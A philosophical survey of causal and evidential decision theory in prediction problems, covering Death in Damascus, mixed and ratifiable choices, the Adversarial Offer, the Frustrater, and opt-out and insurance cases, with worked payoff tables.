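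Plommer criticizes Arntzenius and David Wallace, who both proposed mixed decisions as a way for agents to avoid regret. Plommer thinks Wallace is right about predictors who foresee only the mixture but wrong about another of Egan's cases. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He values killing them at 10 and his own death at −100. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.95 if he presses and 0.05 if he doesn't. Averaging these credences leads him to press with probability 1/22 and to value this mixture at 0, the same as not pressing. But in most of the cases where he presses, he is a psychopath, so the mixture is really worth about −4.3.

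A defender might reply that a die roll doesn't depend on whether Paul is a psychopath, so the outcome of a genuine mixture must be independent of the facts about him. Plommer answers that pressing the button would then no longer be evidence about Paul, although the problem stipulates that it is. The traveller faces the same dilemma. If his indecision resolves independently of where Death is, his chance of surviving is 49.5%, but if Death is right 99% of the time whatever the traveller does, it is 1%, and he can't believe both. This seems to me the decisive point, and it means that nobody can say whether mixing helps him until the story specifies what Death foresees.

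Plommer tentatively accepts Joyce's argument about credences, which doesn't depend on the value of a mixture. The traveller should still end up with a credence of 0.449 that he will go to Aleppo. He may then go to either city, but he has no reason to prefer staying undecided. It remains unclear how he could carry out a choice. As soon as he notices himself packing for Aleppo, his credence that he will go there rises above 0.449 and Damascus looks better. To go to Aleppo, he must either fail to update his beliefs until it is too late to turn back or go through with a journey he has come to regard as a mistake.

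### Too many equilibria, or none

Some problems have several equilibria. In Pruss's game with the $10 fee for box A, taking A and taking B are both ratifiable. The boxes also look equally good at a credence of 5/9 for A, but this equilibrium is unstable, because any shift away from 5/9 grows during deliberation until the agent is sure of one box. In Damascus, deliberation instead moves the traveller's credence back towards 0.449.

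Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* favours a "best-equilibrium" version of CDT, which recommends the equilibrium with the highest expected value for an agent who is in it. Here that is box B, even for an agent who starts out 75% sure of A and would drift to A under Skyrms's rule. This rule resembles EDT in ranking the two boxes by their conditional expectations, $95 for B and $85 for A. But it compares only options that are equilibria under CDT, so it never recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

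The rule doesn't help in Damascus if Death can foresee how indecision resolves, because there is then no equilibrium to choose. Schwarz is unsure how to respond. One could hold that every choice is irrational, that decision theory has no advice to give, or that what rationality requires is indeterminate. One could also add a backup rule. To show why a backup rule is attractive, he imagines a Death who always foresees the outcome of indecision but is right about straight decisions only 60% of the time. Deciding on a city gives the traveller a 40% chance of living, while staying undecided gives him none. It seems the traveller should just decide, although neither decision is ratifiable.

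Gallow, in a comment on Schwarz's post, objects to judging indecision in this way. If indecision is an option for the traveller, and it means death wherever Death is, a follower of CDT should give it zero credence and split their credence evenly between the cities. But an even split between the cities is a state of indecision, so the theory both requires indecision and forbids it. Schwarz replies that indecision is a way for deliberation to end, not a further option, and that a theory which allows deliberation to end there must count any harm that results. I think Schwarz has the stronger argument, though his reply leaves the traveller without any equilibrium.

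Insisting on a ratifiable choice can also cost the agent money. Harper discusses a game of Skyrms's with three shells. A predictor who expects the agent to lift shell 1 puts 10 cents under it and nothing under the others. If he expects shell 2, he puts $10 under it and $100 under shell 3. If he expects shell 3, he puts $20 under it and $200 under shell 2. Only shell 1 is ratifiable. Harper's solution is to mix the other two, lifting shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3, since each then has a causal expectation of $73.33. But if the predictor foresees which shell the agent will actually lift, this mixture yields $13.33 on average, and lifting either shell for certain looks better than mixing. Shell 1 is again the only ratifiable choice, so an agent who insists on ratifiability gets 10 cents when lifting either of the other shells would have yielded at least $10.

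The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a possible backup rule, which Gallow and David Barnett have each proposed. The rule scores each option by how much better or worse it is than its rival, supposing the agent will choose it, and the agent picks the option with the higher score. With the fare at 1, Aleppo scores −0.9 − 9.9 = −10.8 and Damascus scores 0.1 − 8.9 = −8.8, so the traveller stays in Damascus and saves the fare. Jack Spencer objects that in some problems this rule forbids the option the agent is going to take, even though that option has better prospects than any other.

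### Paying for a coin

Arif Ahmed turned the question of what Death can foresee into an objection to CDT in *Dicing with Death* (2014). A merchant offers the traveller a fair coin for a small fee, d. Heads sends him to Aleppo and tails keeps him in Damascus. Death can foresee whether he will accept the offer, and where he will go if he refuses it, but not how the coin will land. Travel is free again. Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out the payoffs:

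| | Death in Aleppo, heads | Death in Aleppo, tails | Death in Damascus, heads | Death in Damascus, tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay for the coin | −d | 10 − d | 10 − d | −d |

Let x be the traveller's probability that Death is in Aleppo. The causal expected values are 10(1 − x) for going, 10x for staying and 5 − d for the coin, where d is the fee. The first two add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and the coin is never the best option. A follower of CDT therefore refuses the coin, however small the fee. A follower of EDT compares 5 − d with the 0.1 that either city offers, and will pay anything up to 4.9. Ahmed thinks that paying is obviously right and that CDT is therefore false. Soares and Levinstein also accept the case as a counterexample in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017).

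Tossing the coin is ratifiable only if it is free. A traveller who is sure that he will toss the coin thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. If the coin is free, all three options are therefore worth 5. If it costs d, he would do better by d if he went straight to either city.

Schwarz's reply, also titled *Dicing with death*, starts from the observation that a follower of CDT can't decide on a city either and so seems bound to stay undecided. Schwarz therefore asks what Death can foresee about indecision as well as about coins. If Death never makes a mistake about the things he can foresee, the average payoffs are:

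| What Death can foresee | Staying undecided, as CDT seems to require | A choice that EDT allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither the coin nor the outcome of indecision | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the outcome of indecision | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

EDT comes out ahead only when Death can foresee the outcome of indecision but not the coin, which is the case Ahmed needs. (Schwarz points out in *More troublesome sequential choices* that the same assumption matters when an agent deals with a seller whose boxes a predictor has filled.) Schwarz adds that the zero for CDT in Ahmed's case is misleading. Indecision is not an equilibrium there, for Plommer's reason, so CDT doesn't recommend it. CDT also doesn't recommend going to either city or tossing the coin.

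Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd. To make it seem less awkward, he supposes that the traveller must give up both arms to buy the coin. If the traveller is sure that he will buy it, he must think that Death's location is independent of how the coin will land. Going straight to Aleppo would then give him the same chance of survival, and he would keep his arms. Still, Schwarz grants that some non-equilibria are better than others, and that deciding on the coin ranks first by the natural measure, which is the expected value of being in each. A causal theorist who adopted that ranking as a backup rule would buy the coin, as Ahmed recommends.

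Lu accepts Ahmed's calculation but disputes the claim that buying the coin is uniquely rational. A traveller who can randomize his own choice has no reason to pay for a coin, and one who can't could toss the penny he was going to give the merchant. Tossing the penny works only if Death can predict it no better than the merchant's coin, and Ahmed can stipulate that Death predicts the penny better.

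Lu then asks how Death could foresee the outcome of the traveller's indecision. Lu argues that Death can't extrapolate from the traveller's past, because nobody has a record of previous meetings with Death. Simulating the traveller's reasoning step by step wouldn't help either, because the simulation would reach the same even balance between the cities and stop there. Lu infers that the problem may not be coherent, but I don't think this follows. The traveller can't tell from his reasons which city he will choose, but his choice may also depend on other things about him, such as the state of his nerve cells. A Death who can simulate those cells might foresee how the tie will break, and still be unable to foresee the toss of a truly indeterministic coin.

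Lu's remaining argument targets the feeling that one ought to pay for the coin. A footballer is about to take a penalty against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of them by reading tiny movements of the kicker's face and muscles. The footballer has a gadget that randomises the direction of the kick at the last moment but leaves a small scar. The footballer should obviously use it, and CDT recommends doing so, because the goalkeeper has not yet made a prediction and the gadget spoils the information he needs. Now suppose the goalkeeper picks a side when the footballer walks onto the pitch, shuts his eyes, and still saves 99%. Lu thinks the gadget would then do nothing except leave a scar. Lu holds that the traveller is in this second situation, because Death made his entry long ago, and that people want to buy the coin because they imagine the first.

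The comparison explains well why the coin looks attractive, but it may not persuade anyone who didn't already accept CDT. Against the goalkeeper with closed eyes, footballers who use the gadget score half the time and the others score one time in a hundred. A follower of EDT will think the higher scoring rate is worth a scar. Lu concedes that followers of CDT do badly in Ahmed's story if it is coherent and they cannot mix for free, but thinks they are unlucky in the situation they face, as two-boxers are in Newcomb's problem.

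## A single offer that loses money on average

The traveller in Damascus cannot call off his appointment, so his story does not show how anyone could profit from a follower of CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer keep the story's instability but turn it into a sale that the agent can refuse. In their *Adversarial Offer*, a seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each, and the buyer may buy at most one. Yesterday the seller forecast his choice and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both believe her forecast is 75% likely to be right. The buyer cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and has no random device that the seller might fail to predict.

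### Why a follower of CDT buys

The contents of the boxes depend on which of three forecasts the seller made:

| Seller's forecast | In B1 | In B2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He buys B1 | $0 | $3 |
| He buys B2 | $3 | $0 |
| He buys nothing | $3 | $3 |

Let p1, p2 and p0 be the buyer's probabilities for these forecasts, in the order of the table. Then

P($3 in B1) = p2 + p0

P($3 in B2) = p1 + p0.

The probabilities that the two boxes are full add up to 1 + p0, which is at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of being full. Buying that box has a causal expected value of at least 1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, while declining is worth $0. A follower of CDT therefore prefers buying a box to declining, whatever he believes about the forecast.

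Someone who buys B1 finds $3 in it only if the seller's forecast was wrong, so he loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). The same is true of B2. A follower of EDT declines the offer because of this expected loss. A follower of CDT expects the same loss once he has paid, because his purchase is evidence about the forecast.

The size of the gain he expects beforehand depends on his act credences. Suppose that when the seller is wrong about someone who buys a box, she always expected him to buy the other one, and that when she is wrong about someone who declines, she was equally likely to have named either box. The causal expectations are then:

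| What the buyer expects to do | Buy B1 | Buy B2 | Decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy B1 for certain | −$0.25 | $1.25 | $0 |
| Buy B2 for certain | $1.25 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Buy one or the other, at even odds | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 |
| Decline for certain | $1.63 | $1.63 | $0 |

Declining is not the best option in any row. It looks worst to a buyer who is sure he will decline, because he thinks both boxes are probably full.

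### How accurate the seller must be

The seller does not need to be right 75% of the time. Suppose that her accuracy is 1/2 + e and that the prize is X dollars. The buyer is sure to want a box if X/2 − 1 is above zero, so the prize must be more than $2. The seller makes 1 − (1/2 − e)X on an average sale, which is a profit if

X < 2/(1 − 2e).

Any prize between $2 and 2/(1 − 2e) dollars therefore works, and such a prize exists whenever the seller predicts better than a coin toss. The upper limit is $4 at 75% accuracy, $10 at 90%, and about $2.04 at 51%. At 51% accuracy and with a prize of $2.02, the buyer expects to gain at least a cent but loses about a cent on average. The seller could make up for the thin margin by charging $1,000 a box and raising the prize in proportion.

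### Other offers of the same kind

*Why Take Both Boxes?*, by Spencer and Wells, describes a similar predictor called the *Frustrater*. An agent may take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that together contain $100. If the Frustrater expected the agent to take one of the boxes, the $100 is in the other. If he expected the agent to take the envelope, each box contains $50. The expected payoffs that CDT assigns to the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one of them is $50 or more, and a follower of CDT never takes the envelope. If the Frustrater is right 90% of the time and otherwise expected the agent to take the other box, people who take a box average $10.

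Nobody in this story gives up their own money. But if the agent had to pay $40 for a box and the envelope were empty, every payoff would fall by $40 and the agent would lose money on average, as in the Adversarial Offer.

Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, so they need to explain why being poorer counts against the box-taker here but not against the two-boxer. They use a variant in which the agent presses a white or a black button, with either hand, and receives the contents of the box of that colour. The predictor has put $100 in one box, trying to choose the one whose button the agent will not press. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5, but the predictor is 90% reliable about right-handed presses and only 50% reliable about left-handed ones. Right-handers average 0.1 × 100 + 5 = $15 and left-handers average $50, even though pressing a given button with the right hand is always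 $5 better than pressing it with the left. One-boxers are rich because they choose in rooms that contain a million dollars, whereas left-handers and right-handers all choose in rooms that contain $105. Spencer and Wells therefore attribute the difference between left-handers' and right-handers' winnings to how they choose.

The rooms in the Adversarial Offer are not equal in this way, because the seller leaves $6 in the boxes for someone she expects to decline and $3 for someone she expects to buy. But someone who declines takes none of the $6, so the extra money does not explain why the buyer ends up worse off.

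Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* adds a choice before the Frustrater problem. The agent can enter Room 1 and receive $35, or enter Room 2 and face the Frustrater. Room 2 looks better because anyone who enters can take the $40 envelope. But an agent who knows that it follows CDT expects to take a box there and find it empty. It values Room 2 at about $0 if the predictor is nearly perfect, and at $26 in a milder example of Spencer's, so it chooses the $35.

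This violates what Spencer calls the *Guaranteed Principle*, which says that a rational agent prefers a decision with an option it knows will pay some amount to a decision in which every option pays less. Spencer's reason is that a rational agent never prefers to have fewer options. He thinks entering Room 1 is a sensible precaution for an agent that is going to take a box, and that the agent's mistake is being disposed to take one. A defender of CDT could reject the principle, but would then have to explain why an agent that expects to choose rationally should pay to avoid a choice.

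*Frustration and Delay* describes a case where CDT turns down free money. One of two boxes holds $1,000,000. The agent may take a box now, or accept $1,000 and choose a box in five minutes. A brain scan has already determined which box the agent will ultimately take. Taking one of the boxes now has a causal expectation of at least $500,000. But if the experimenters put the million in the box the agent will not take, the agent expects to pick the empty one later, so waiting seems to be worth little more than the $1,000. It therefore chooses at once, giving up the $1,000 and gaining nothing in return.

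A predictor can also repeat an offer. In one such game, the player picks "zero" or "one", or leaves. If the predictor forecast the pick correctly, the player loses 1 and the game continues. If the forecast was wrong, the player wins 3 and the game ends. The player's probabilities for the two forecasts add up to 1, so at least one of the picks must seem to have at least an even chance of beating the forecast. The causal expectation of that pick for the round is at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. A long run of losses is evidence that the predictor is accurate, but accuracy concerns the probability of a forecast given the matching pick, and the causal formula uses the unconditional probabilities. A player who considers one round at a time therefore never leaves, and against a perfect predictor loses forever.

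Looking ahead helps against some predictors. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the player loses nine rounds on average before it wins one, so playing to the end is worth 3 − 9 = −6. A player who foresees this counts a loss now as costing 7, which is 1 now and 6 later. At even odds, it values the round at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 7 = −2, so it would rather leave than play to the end. If the predictor is right 80% of the time, playing to the end is worth 3 − 4 = −1. A loss now then costs at most 2, so the player values the round at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 or more, and even a far-sighted player may stay in a game that costs it 1 on average.

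### Whether anyone can forecast the buyer

The seller needs only a slight edge over chance to meet the accuracy condition, so a defender of CDT would find it hard to maintain that such sellers couldn't exist. Oesterheld and Conitzer point to rock-paper-scissors, in which most people follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. By October 2020, one online bot had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

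With a record like that, the bot's owner could run an Adversarial Offer, paying $6 to anyone who beats the bot and collecting $5 from anyone who loses to it. Whatever the bot throws, one of the player's three moves wins, one loses and one ties. The causal expectations of the three moves therefore add up to $1, so at least one move has an expectation of 33 cents or more, and a follower of CDT accepts the game. If the bot kept up its record of 1.61 wins per loss against people playing for money, the owner would collect $5 × 1.61 = $8.05 for every $6 she paid out.

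The defender can reply that someone with such habits is not following CDT, because a true follower would outthink the seller or act randomly. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer by making the buyer a deterministic computer program, which a seller with its source code can predict perfectly, however clever the program is. The defender would then have to say that no such program can follow CDT, which is a strange limit to put on a theory of choice.

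*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) defends two-boxing but argues that Newcomb's problem isn't science fiction, because a predictor could use present-day methods to exploit statistical patterns and be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. Such patterns may be less useful to the seller of the two boxes. People can have a lasting opinion about one-boxing before they face Newcomb's problem, but B1 and B2 are alike, so a buyer's opinions about decision theory don't reveal which one he will pick. The seller has to know the buyer's habits, as the bot's programmers do.

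Neal thinks a predictor would have to simulate people's thoughts to forecast their choices almost perfectly. A person deciding whether to take one box could then not rule out being in the simulation. A simulated choice affects what goes into the box, so on Neal's view even CDT recommends one-boxing in that case.

The same reasoning can favour declining the Adversarial Offer. Suppose the buyer thinks he is equally likely to be the real buyer or an exact copy run by the seller, and cares about the real buyer's money in either case. He also expects his counterpart to buy a box, with either box equally likely. Declining is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = $1, because if he is the copy, declining leads the seller to fill both boxes for the real buyer. Buying a box is worth only $0.50. If he expects his counterpart to decline, buying looks better again, so the possibility of being a copy doesn't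 determine what he should do. But a critic of CDT can avoid this complication by having the seller study the buyer's habits or code without running a copy of him.

CDT's best-known advantage is supposed to be its advice in Newcomb's problem, where someone predicts the agent's choice, so it would be odd to defend the theory by saying it was never meant for people whom others can predict.

### Tossing a coin

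If the buyer lets a fair coin choose the box and the seller cannot foresee the toss, he finds $3 at least half the time and gains at least $0.50 on average. But CDT never ranks the toss above the better of the two direct choices, as with the merchant's coin in Damascus. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically is also following CDT. If B1 always contains an extra cent, there may be no tie to break.

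Some followers of CDT might still toss a coin whenever they are indifferent. The seller could respond by leaving both boxes empty for anyone she expects to do this, but then the buyer would no longer be sure that one box is full. If he assigns probability s to both being empty, his probabilities of finding money in B1 and in B2 add up to at least 1 − s, so his expected gain from buying the better box is at least 3(1 − s)/2 − 1. This lower bound is positive only if s is below 1/3. A buyer who thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that the seller took him for a coin-tosser may therefore decline and lose nothing.

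The seller could raise the prize to make up for the buyer's doubts. If s is 1/2, the prize must exceed $4 to be sure of tempting him. To profit on average, she must then be right more than 75% of the time about buyers who pick a box without flipping a coin.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's simpler remedy is to let the seller watch the buyer. She fills the boxes according to her forecast, as before, but empties them if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing the coin now causes the boxes to be empty, so buying a box at random has a causal expectation of about −$1, and no follower of CDT will do it. That leaves him with the original three options, and by the original proof he prefers buying a box to declining.

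Spencer and Wells also suppose that the Frustrater severely punishes agents who randomise. Anyone who accepts that the Frustrater can forecast which box an agent will buy has little reason to object that this penalty rigs the game, because noticing that the agent has taken out a coin requires less skill than making that forecast.

### Whether CDT really recommends buying

None of the buyer's three options is ratifiable, because whichever one he is sure he will choose, another looks better. If the seller cannot foresee a coin toss and does not punish it, a defender of causal decision theory who insists on ratifiability can recommend an even mixture of B1 and B2, which is ratifiable and makes money. If she leaves the boxes empty for anyone she expects to randomise, the mixture is not ratifiable either, since a buyer who is sure he will toss a coin expects empty boxes and would rather decline.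 Declining is still not ratifiable, since a buyer who is sure he will decline expects full boxes and would rather buy.

The seller gets this result only if she reacts to the randomising itself. Suppose instead that she does a fixed number of trial runs of the buyer's decision procedure, including its random element, and that the payoffs depend only on those runs and his final choice. Then some mixture of his options is always ratifiable. This follows from a fixed-point theorem, because the expected payoffs vary continuously with the mixture.

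Schwarz denies that CDT recommends a purchase. He favours a version of CDT that evaluates the options by the buyer's credences at the time of choice. On this version, none of the three options is rational and the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than a follower of EDT, who gets nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer aim their argument at what they call orthodox CDT, which Schwarz takes to mean CDT applied to the credences an agent has before deliberating. Elsewhere, Schwarz calls that theory a strawman and says he knows of nobody who has defended it. In a comment, Gallow reports having heard people defend it in conversation, but reserves "orthodox" for the view Armendt defends, which doesn't require deliberation to have finished.

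CDT never permits the buyer to decline both boxes, although declining is the only one of the three options that avoids an average loss. The proof that some box is worth at least $0.50 holds for every set of credences, including those the buyer has at the moment of choice, so declining never has the highest causal expectation. Schwarz is right that nobody can follow CDT by buying a box that he already fully expects to buy, but a purchase can have the highest causal expectation for a buyer who is still unsure what he will do.

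If the seller can foresee how indecision ends, the problem has no equilibrium. Schwarz thinks that declining, which would avoid the loss, is then intuitively better than buying. He would need a backup rule to turn this intuition into advice, and the advice would depend heavily on the rule. Spencer and Wells describe a version of ratificationism that ranks options by their conditional expectations when none is ratifiable. A buyer who used it would decline.

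Gallow and Barnett's proposed backup rule gives the opposite answer. It scores each option on the supposition that the agent chooses it. If the agent supposes that he buys a box, he expects to do $0.25 worse than if he had declined. If he supposes that he declines, he expects to do $1.63 worse than if he had bought. Buying therefore gets the better score, and the seller makes 25 cents on average.

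In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer show that it is hard to find any rule that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope from the Frustrater. When they double the money in the boxes from $100 to $200, Gallow's rule switches from recommending the envelope to recommending a box, although the predictor is just as good at frustrating the agent as before.

Borchert and Spencer then add the option of paying $20 for the envelope, which the agent can still take for free. A second predictor has added $40 to the envelope and to each box if it expected the agent to pay. Paying, like one-boxing, is evidence of extra money but does not cause it to be there. Someone who two-boxes and also takes the envelope from the Frustrater should presumably take the free envelope here. With perfectly reliable predictors, EDT and a theory of Spencer's recommend paying, while CDT and Gallow's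 rule recommend a box. Borchert and Spencer conclude that it is harder than philosophers had realised to endorse both two-boxing and taking the Frustrater's envelope.

### Several probabilities, judged by the worst

The proof that the buyer wants a box assumes that he assigns precise probabilities to the three forecasts, and perhaps he should not. He may be able to learn from the seller's record how often she is right about people who buy B1, but not how likely it is that she expected him to buy it. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that he might consider several probability distributions and judge each option by the one that is worst for it.

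Suppose the buyer is sure he will buy one of the boxes but considers every credence a, from 0 to 1, that it will be B1. With the seller's mistakes as in the earlier table, the probability of finding $3 in B1 is 0.75 − 0.5a, which ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, and the range for B2 is the same. At worst, either box is worth 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −$0.25, so he declines. For other prizes and levels of accuracy, the worst value of a box also equals what people who buy it gain or lose on average. A buyer with this set of distributions therefore refuses the offers on which the seller would profit and accepts the ones on which she would lose. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more under every distribution.

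The buyer avoids the loss because he follows the worst-case rule, not merely because he lacks a precise probability. A more permissive rule allows any option that is best on at least one of the distributions he considers. Declining is not best on any of them, so a buyer who used that rule would still have to buy. The worst-case rule also gives him a reason to choose between the boxes by tossing a coin, if he safely can, since an even mixture of the boxes is worth $0.50 on every distribution he considers.

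The drawback is that without a coin he turns down both boxes, even though every distribution he takes seriously makes at least one of them a good buy. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent should always accept one of two complementary bets like these, but Oesterheld and Conitzer cite Seamus Bradley's argument that an agent with imprecise probabilities need not. This approach seems the most promising way to keep two-boxing and avoid the loss, but it replaces maximising causal expectation with a more cautious rule.

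### Risk aversion

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that the envelope appeals simply because it is the safe option. He uses Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, in which an agent values an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement multiplied by a weight. In an ordinary expected utility calculation, the weight is the probability p of doing at least that well, but a risk-averse agent uses a smaller weight, such as p².

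Suppose that the agent gives probability 0.5 to the forecast that it takes the envelope and 0.25 to each of the others. It then has a 0.75 chance of finding at least $50 in a given box and a 0.25 chance of finding $100. With p² as the weight, the box is worth

50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = $31.25,

and the agent prefers the $40 envelope. If it keeps updating its credences as it deliberates, and the predictor is right 90% of the time, it ends up about 85% confident of taking the envelope. At that point it is indifferent among all three options, so it may take the envelope but doesn't have to. An agent that expects to take the envelope also has no reason to pay to stay out of Room 2. Solomon does not claim that risk aversion is rational. If it isn't, he thinks, a causal theorist can dismiss the attraction of the envelope as a familiar mistake.

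This may explain why people like the envelope, but it gives limited protection against a bookmaker, who can raise the stakes. Borchert and Spencer double the money in the boxes to $200. An agent with the same attitude to risk then values the better box at $50 or more, whatever its credences are, and never takes the envelope.

The same adjustment works in the Adversarial Offer. With p² as the weight, a box with an even chance of holding X dollars is worth X/4 − 1 dollars to the buyer, so the prize must exceed $4 to be sure of tempting him. A seller who is right 90% of the time can offer $5. The buyer then values the better box at $0.25 or more but loses $0.50 on average. When the buyer is risk-averse, the seller needs a more accurate forecast, but with one she can still profit unless the buyer gives no weight to an even chance of a gain.

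### What the builder of an offer must stipulate

Neal lists conditions that a situation must meet to count as Newcomb's problem, and several of them also apply to a sale. A critic who wants a losing offer to count against CDT should settle the following points, most of which rule out one of the escapes above.

| Stipulation | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- |
| The buyer knows the rules, may walk away for free, and cares only about the money from this one sale | The loss may be due to surprise or pressure, or he may be trying to influence later forecasts |
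| The seller finishes her forecast and seals the boxes before he starts to deliberate | His deliberation may affect the contents, which gives CDT a causal reason to decline |
| The prize is more than twice the price, but less than the price divided by the seller's chance of error | Either he may not want a box, or she does not profit |
| The seller's accuracy holds for buyers of either box, and nothing he notices while deliberating changes it | He may have good reason to think that he has outwitted her |
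| The seller can also forecast a choice that he makes on a whim | By staying undecided he makes money |
| He has no random device that she cannot foresee, or she empties the boxes when she sees him use one | He can toss a coin and make money |
| He gives a probability below 1/3 to both boxes being empty, if the prize is $3 | Declining may have the highest causal expectation |
| He is sure that he is not the seller's simulation of the buyer | His choice may help to fill the boxes |
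| He has a single probability for each forecast | He can judge each box by the worst case and decline |
| He is neutral about risk, or the seller is accurate enough to offer a larger prize | He may prefer the safety of declining |

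## Bets before and after a predicted choice that give a sure loss

People who buy a box in the Adversarial Offer lose 25 cents on average, but one in four gains $2. Critics have added a second decision to produce a loss that is the same whatever the seller predicted.

One idea is to let the buyer return the box for a small fee. Once he has paid $1 for B1, he thinks it is probably empty, so he would pay the fee to get his dollar back, leaving him with a certain loss equal to the fee. But Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a sophisticated buyer may foresee the return and buy nothing, so they put the extra decision before the sale.

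### Paying on Monday to avoid Tuesday's offer

In *Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out*, the seller makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the two boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer if he pays her $0.20. She does not try to forecast whether he will pay. He knows all the rules, and he has no way of binding himself on Monday to a course of action on Tuesday. His possible plans have these results:

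| Plan | She forecast B1 | She forecast B2 | She forecast no purchase | Average for people who do this |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay to cancel | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Don't pay, buy B1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 | −$0.25 |
| Don't pay, buy B2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 | −$0.25 |
| Don't pay, buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A buyer who pays on Monday loses 20 cents whatever the forecast, though he could have kept the money by refusing both offers. He pays because he knows that otherwise he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy one of the boxes, even if he can't yet tell which. On Monday the purchase is still in the future, and he predicts its result as an onlooker would, so he values not paying at −$0.25.

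If the seller's accuracy is r, she can charge any fee below 1 − 3(1 − r) dollars, which is 25 cents at 75% accuracy and 70 cents at 90%. A buyer who followed EDT on Monday but knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay. At 75% accuracy, the seller, like the buyer, expects him to lose 25 cents if he goes on to buy a box, so she hopes he won't pay the 20-cent fee. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the prospect of Tuesday's purchase creates the Dutch book, not the use of CDT on Monday.

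The argument assumes that on Monday the buyer predicts Tuesday's act instead of supposing it with the do-operator. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines a version of CDT for a series of decisions that applies do() to each future act as well as the present one. Under this definition, Monday's buyer values the purchase as he will value it on Tuesday, at 50 cents or more. So he keeps his 20 cents, buys a box, and loses 25 cents on average. The extra use of do() prevents the sure loss only by making him ignore on Monday what he knows about how such purchases turn out, and it is hard to see why he should ignore this before he has begun to choose.

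A defender might reply that CDT often gives different advice at different times, sometimes for good reason. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent who can pay $300,000, before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. A follower of CDT signs, because the contract makes one-boxing better by $1,000 and so leads the predictor to put the million in the box. After the prediction, signing is pointless. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this change of advice because the agent can no longer influence what is in the box. They add that EDT changes its advice similarly when both boxes are transparent. A follower of EDT would pay to commit to one-boxing before looking, but takes both boxes after seeing the contents.

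In the opt-out case, the seller has already made her forecast on Sunday, and the buyer learns nothing new about the boxes between Monday and Tuesday. His estimate changes only because the purchase has become his present choice, so CDT's defence of precommitment doesn't apply.

Schwarz instead questions whether the buyer should expect to buy, and his answer to the single offer also applies on Tuesday. If the seller can't predict how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer expects to profit by staying undecided and has no reason to pay on Monday. If the seller can predict it, a buyer who expects to follow Schwarz's intuition that buying nothing is better also has no reason to pay.

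Someone might hold that rationality gives no advice on Tuesday. The buyer's decision on Monday then depends on what he expects to do on Tuesday. If c is his probability of buying a box, and he otherwise buys nothing, not paying is worth −0.25c dollars, so he pays the 20 cents only if c is above 0.8. Schwarz finds this tolerable, because the payment is a sensible precaution for someone who knows he is inclined to make a stupid purchase. This reply shows that the payment need not be CDT's fault. But Schwarz calls the purchase stupid, and CDT never ranks buying nothing above buying a box.

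### Newcomb Insurance

Ahmed (2014), in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, puts the extra decision after the predicted choice. In the example *Newcomb Insurance*, the agent first faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise. After choosing, but before the opaque box is opened, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

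| Sequence | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One box, bet "right" | 100 + 25 = $125 | 0 − 75 = −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | 100 − 25 = $75 | 0 + 75 = $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | 100 − 75 = $25 | 0 + 25 = $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | 100 + 75 = $175 | 0 − 25 = −$25 |

A sophisticated agent starts from the bet and works backward. If the predictor's accuracy is r, betting "right" is worth 25r − 75(1 − r) = 100r − 75 dollars, and betting "wrong" is worth the same amount with the sign reversed. Suppose that r is 95%. The agent then knows that it will bet "right" whichever boxes it takes. If p is its probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing, the causal expectations in the first stage are

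one box: 125p − 75(1 − p) = 200p − 75

two boxes: 25.

One-boxing is better when p is above a half, and two-boxing when it is below. The coming bet gives the agent a causal reason to do whatever the predictor predicted. As the agent leans towards one option, it becomes more confident that the predictor predicted that option, which makes it lean further.

So the agent bets "right" whether it takes one box or two. Whatever the forecast was, it would have made $50 more by making the other choice of boxes and betting "wrong". This isn't a Dutch book, since an agent that takes two boxes and bets "right" is certain to gain $25.

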